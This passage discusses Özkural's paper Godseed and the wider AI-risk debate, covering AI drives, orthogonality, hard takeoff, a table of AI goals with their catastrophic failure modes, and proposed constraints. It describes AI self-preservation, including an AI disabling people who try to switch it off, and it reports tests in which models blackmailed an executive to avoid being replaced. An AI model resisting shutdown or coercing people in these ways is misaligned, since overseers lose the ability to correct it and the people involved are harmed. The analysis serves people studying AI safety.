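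He wanted goals that any civilised agent could accept, including an extraterrestrial one, because he thought Friendly AI put too much faith in people. He asked whether people would use a working CEV to explore other star systems or to get luxury homes and sports cars. He also thought that nobody could combine human preferences into one coherent set, because they "contradict wildly and manifestly". Corrupt people, he believed, would soon exploit any powerful AI that served humans. Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem of contradiction by having the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, though that might leave it little to do.

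### The AI drives hypothesis

*Godseed* is mainly a reply to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent the same few "drives". Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make fewer if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire metal and energy and to improve its planning program, since these would help it make more. Self-preservation, greed and self-improvement all serve the goal, so nobody has to program them in. Özkural credits Omohundro with the paperclip example, but Omohundro's own example was a chess-playing robot.

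Özkural replies that the analysis doesn't cover every design. He says a program that only answers questions has no goal beyond answering correctly, and compares it to a classifier that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He calls it science fiction to worry that a politician might ask such a machine how to win an election and get a plan that ends humanity. For agents, he proposes removing full autonomy, adding constraints or choosing selfless goals that have an end point.

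None of this refutes Omohundro's reasoning about the agents it was meant for. Özkural accepts that open-ended, selfish goals are harmful in a fully autonomous agent, and that programmers might install "inane motivations" by mistake, but he objects that programmers don't have to build agents with such goals.

### A long chain of unlikely events

Özkural's name for the opposing view is "AI eschatology", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. He accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of making an improbable event seem probable by asking readers to grant a long series of assumptions, each only slightly fantastical. He takes four of them from Goertzel's essay on the Scary Idea:

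- A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't begin with a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

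The arithmetic behind the objection is sound. If a disaster requires four independent events, each with an even chance, its probability is about 6 per cent. To reach Özkural's example figure of 20 per cent, each event would need a probability of about 67 per cent. Yudkowsky had used the same rule about added details against other futurists on SL4 in 2006.

But these four claims are not independent. The first two describe different ways of ending up with an unfriendly AI, one for a mind unlike ours and one for a mind rather like ours, so the argument needs only the one that applies to the design somebody builds. The fourth mostly follows from the other three. Multiplying the probabilities of all four therefore makes the danger look smaller than it would be if the claims were true.

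Other sceptics have used the same argument. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, said that a failure at any point in the sequence would prevent the apocalypse, and the subtitle of Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) makes the same point. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has answered it twice. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argues that there are endlessly many routes to a dangerous AI, including someone building one on purpose. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, adds that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated. The 2021 reply is better, because present harms don't show that extinction is likely. But every route to extinction requires an AI powerful enough to cause it, and Özkural attacks that step hardest.

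He calls hard takeoff the "Achilles' heel" of the position. Experiments and manufacturing take time, so he expected physical bottlenecks to slow progress considerably after 2030. Without them, his projections gave a singularity by 2035. He thought that only a very large nation could pay for such rapid change, and that more probably the whole world would take part. He called the idea that it could happen in a garage pseudo-science. Yampolskiy reports that a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control.

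Yet Özkural had forecast that his own firm would reach trans-sapient performance by 2018, and he preferred small teams. He could hold both views, because a program can outperform people on a benchmark without transforming the world. But his forecast and his preference for small teams do make the garage scenario sound less absurd. Even a slow, worldwide takeoff would help only if people noticed their mistakes in time.

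### Whether more intelligence brings safer conduct

Özkural gives two reasons to expect smarter machines to be safer. First, heavy industrial robots have killed people, and a more intelligent robot could recognise an emergency and react in time. Second, he argues that more intelligence helps an agent understand the world, including ethics, and form better goals. He thinks maximising paperclips is a misleading example because "intelligent action requires intelligent goals".

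Bostrom accepted the first point for weak machines only. In a passage in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*, he imagines decades in which driverless buses swerve into oncoming traffic and military drones fire into crowds. Activists predict catastrophe, but accidents become rarer as the machines get smarter, and the activists look foolish. The record seems to show that smarter machines are safer. Bostrom worries that this could be true "when dumb" but false once the machine is smart. Greater skill reduces accidents, which are failures to do what the designers intended, but it doesn't help when a machine is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

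The usual answer to Özkural's second point is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scoring so that the program plays to lose, a deeper search makes it better at losing. It might model its opponent superbly and still play to lose. Bostrom put an early version of the thesis to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in December 1998, when Yudkowsky still thought it would be good to let a superintelligence choose its own morality.

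*Godseed* itself supports the thesis. Özkural writes that intelligence is "merely to predict well", and a good predictor can know what people consider wrong without caring about it. He also describes a pleasure-seeking machine, far smarter than a human, that lies, steals and murders. If intelligence reliably improved an agent's goals, that machine's goals would have improved. Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, argued that an AI with such absurd goals would be too unstable to become dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that an AI that pursued a bad goal effectively would be extremely stable.

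The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't give the probability that developers will build a capable AI with bad goals. Tests of current models provide a little evidence about that probability. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen leading models acting as email agents in fictional companies. In one test, the model discovered that an executive was planning to replace it and was also having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before doing it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

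Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that misbehaviour of this kind is rare and human-like, and shows no sign of alien drives. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. Humans do blackmail people to keep their jobs, so the behaviour doesn't suggest a mind with incomprehensible aims. But this doesn't help Özkural much, since he thought a human-like AI could turn out to be a psychopath. The Anthropic tests didn't isolate the effect of intelligence, so they can't show that smarter models behave worse. They do show that a model can know an ethical rule and break it, which undermines Özkural's inference from ethical knowledge to ethical conduct.

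### Eleven goals and what goes wrong with them

Özkural states his goals, which he calls meta-rules, in words. He refers to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for mathematical versions of some of them, such as agents that seek knowledge or survival. He meant to list the goals from least to most dangerous, but by the end he had concluded that the line between benevolent and malevolent was too unclear to order them that way, and that no rule on the list was purely good or purely evil.

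| Goal | How it could go wrong | What might make it better |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and spread life and culture | The AI decimates humanity to save the biosphere | He offers no specific fix and rates this goal the best |
| Maximise the number of free minds | It fills the universe with small, identical minds, or with so many cultures that resources run out | Minimum standards for a mind, set out in a kind of constitution |
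| Maximise intelligence | It uses up the solar system to improve its predictions | Other goals alongside it |
| Maximise wisdom | It tortures people to measure their tolerance of pain, or digitises whole star systems | A fair society that gains wisdom collectively |
| Maximise energy production | It turns the Earth into a nuclear furnace and fossil-fuel dump | Human control, as in an automated energy ministry |
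| Behave like a human | It could become a Gandhi or a Hitler | A society of such minds that balance one another |
| Seek pleasure | It deceives and kills for small satisfactions | Good manners, like those of a trained pet |
| Accelerate evolution | It wastes resources and creates predators and prey | Other approaches alongside it |
| Survive | It removes every possible threat, starting with humans | A secure energy supply, which might make it peaceful |
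| Maximise control | It puts sensors and back doors into every person and gadget | More control for individuals over their own lives |
| Maximise capital | It wages wars and subverts governments | Prosperity that everyone shares |

The first goal is the most instructive because Özkural thought it the best. Suppose the AI measures life by the number of species and predicts that human industry will wipe out 100,000 of them. It could prevent most of these extinctions by killing nine-tenths of humanity, and the human species would still survive. The loss of culture should count against the plan, but how much depends on how culture is defined. Özkural considers counting only useful scientific information and technological designs, which the AI could produce itself, so the plan gets a high score. People would naturally try to switch the AI off, and it can't bring life to barren planets if it is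 off, so it has a reason to disable its opponents first. This is the kind of AI drive Omohundro described, and here it arises from an unselfish goal.

Here Özkural concedes much of the case he rejects. He can still say that the danger is conditional, because he explicitly sets aside how an AI could become so capable. If nobody builds such an agent, or if it arrives slowly and under control, the disasters in the table don't happen. But he can no longer argue that a well-meant goal is enough. In his conclusion he admits that any such design is a gamble, because people can't know what a much greater intelligence would do with the rules they give it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier verdict that the whole argument is not "truly worthy of our consideration".

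The repairs in the last column also bring him closer to Yudkowsky. *Godseed* cites a 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky argues that a future without human values would be worthless from a human point of view, and that those values are too complex to reduce to a simple rule. Özkural hoped to do without them, but whenever one of his simple rules goes wrong, he repairs it by adding fairness, freedom, variety or peace. He took these values from people, though extraterrestrials may share them.

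### The remedies

Özkural first suggests making the goals selfless, as his life-and-culture goal already was. An AI would seek everyone's survival rather than its own, or try to make everyone richer rather than maximise its own capital. This should stop it from hoarding resources for its own sake. But it would still seek them as a means to its goals, and an AI trying to maximise everyone's survival might confine people for their own protection.

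A hybrid design has several goals that are meant to balance one another, so that the AI doesn't become obsessed with one. Whether they do depends on how the designer combines them. If a unit of energy can produce either three points' worth of knowledge or two points' worth of life, an AI that simply adds up the points will use all its energy on knowledge. The designer could prevent this by setting a minimum for each goal, or by making each further point of the same kind worth less, but Özkural doesn't say how he would do it. He also considers letting the goals evolve through mutation and selection, which he writes might or might not eventually produce excellent characters.

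His universal constraints limit the resources an AI can use, whatever its goals. For example, it might have a fixed region of space, period of time and budget of energy. Once it has used these up, it stops and waits for a new command, which is what he means by semi-autonomy. The limits are meant to stop an AI from transforming the whole world to finish a small task. Because effects could spread beyond the permitted region, he added a rule against interfering with anything outside it. An AI might also persuade people to act for it, or build another AI that has no budget. Elsewhere in the paper he calls kill-switches insane and refuses to have one fitted to a simulation of his own brain, although a budget that halts the agent when it runs out does much the same thing on a schedule.

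The generalised robot laws extend Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, under which robots protect humans, to cover all intelligent agents. Özkural's AI would avoid damaging any such agent or shortening its life. A strict version would leave the AI almost unable to act, since even building a road slightly changes many people's chances of dying. A looser version would need someone to decide which risks are acceptable, which brings back the ethical judgement the law was meant to replace.

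The "prime directive", a phrase from *Star Trek*, forbids the AI to interfere with what other intelligent agents do. Özkural suggests the AI could learn to keep its actions statistically independent of theirs. If *a* is something the AI might do and *b* something a person might do, the rule requires roughly that P(*b* | *a*) = P(*b*), so the AI's action doesn't change the probability of the person's. This would rule out coercion, but also warning someone about a fire, because a useful warning changes what the person does next.

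Özkural noticed that such an AI would be socially awkward, and proposed giving it social instincts too. He borrowed the main one, attachment learning, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The AI would become attached to a particular person, stay close to them and learn by imitation. Something like pride and shame would help it absorb ethical rules. The weakness is that an AI that imitates people would also pick up their faults, and Özkural complains earlier in the paper that humans in general are not good at ethics.

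In 2012 he had told Kruel that rules against harmful behaviour wouldn't help. In *Godseed* he writes that designers can build in as many constraints as they like, and he doesn't explain the change. His most careful proposal is a moral version of the Turing test, which an AI would have to pass before anyone let it operate. He adds that passing may not be enough and that people must also verify the AI's internal mechanism. Verification would help with an AI that behaves well only while it is weak, the problem Yudkowsky had put to Goertzel in 2003, provided that people can understand the mechanism well enough.

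Özkural imagined semi-autonomous systems that would mine and farm on Mars, supply water and food to millions of people, and reforest the Earth. Each government ministry could have one, and citizens could watch it work and change it as it ran. He wanted these machines to be "subservient to our will", although he had objected to Friendly AI because he thought corrupt people would exploit its subservience. The same objection applies to an energy ministry's system that obeys whoever is in charge.

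### The blog and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Özkural also attacked these ideas on his blog. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy list one of the posts, "Censored Criticism on the Wikipedia Article About AI Eschatology", in their references. The title suggests that he believed someone had suppressed criticism of the AI-risk position on Wikipedia. He also used the label "AI eschatology" in *Godseed*.

The language of the dispute was often rude. Yampolskiy collects some of the terms sceptics have used for AI safety researchers and their concerns, including "crypto-religious", "mendacious FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and "alchemists". "AI eschatology" is a similar term. It implies that the other side holds a faith, which doesn't answer an argument about what a goal-seeking machine would do. Yampolskiy's own term for the more extreme sceptics, "AI risk deniers", is not much kinder and invites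 a comparison with climate change denial. He reserves it for people who reject any concern about AI, including systems already in use. Özkural doesn't fit that description, since he worried about drone strikes and about people who would use robots for evil deeds.

Ozkural commented briefly on LessWrong about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Quillette credits, more than any other book, with changing concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". His comment began "I didn't read it", but he said he had looked at the contents and knew the material from Bostrom's earlier papers. He judged that Bostrom was "vastly exaggerating the risks". He argued that AI would be as pervasive as the internet, and that only a "spook/military like mindset" would expect a few powerful organisations to own it and dominate the world. He found it just as implausible that developers would be ignorant enough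 to let AI agents escape from their labs and start killing people.

He was right that AI would spread widely, but that hasn't prevented concentration. A few companies train and control the systems that huge numbers of people now use. The remark about ignorant developers misses Bostrom's argument about accidents, in which years of good results reassure competent developers. Özkural might have answered that argument if he had read the book. Goertzel did read it, and was struck by how closely it resembled what Yudkowsky had been writing on mailing lists and blogs for about fifteen years.
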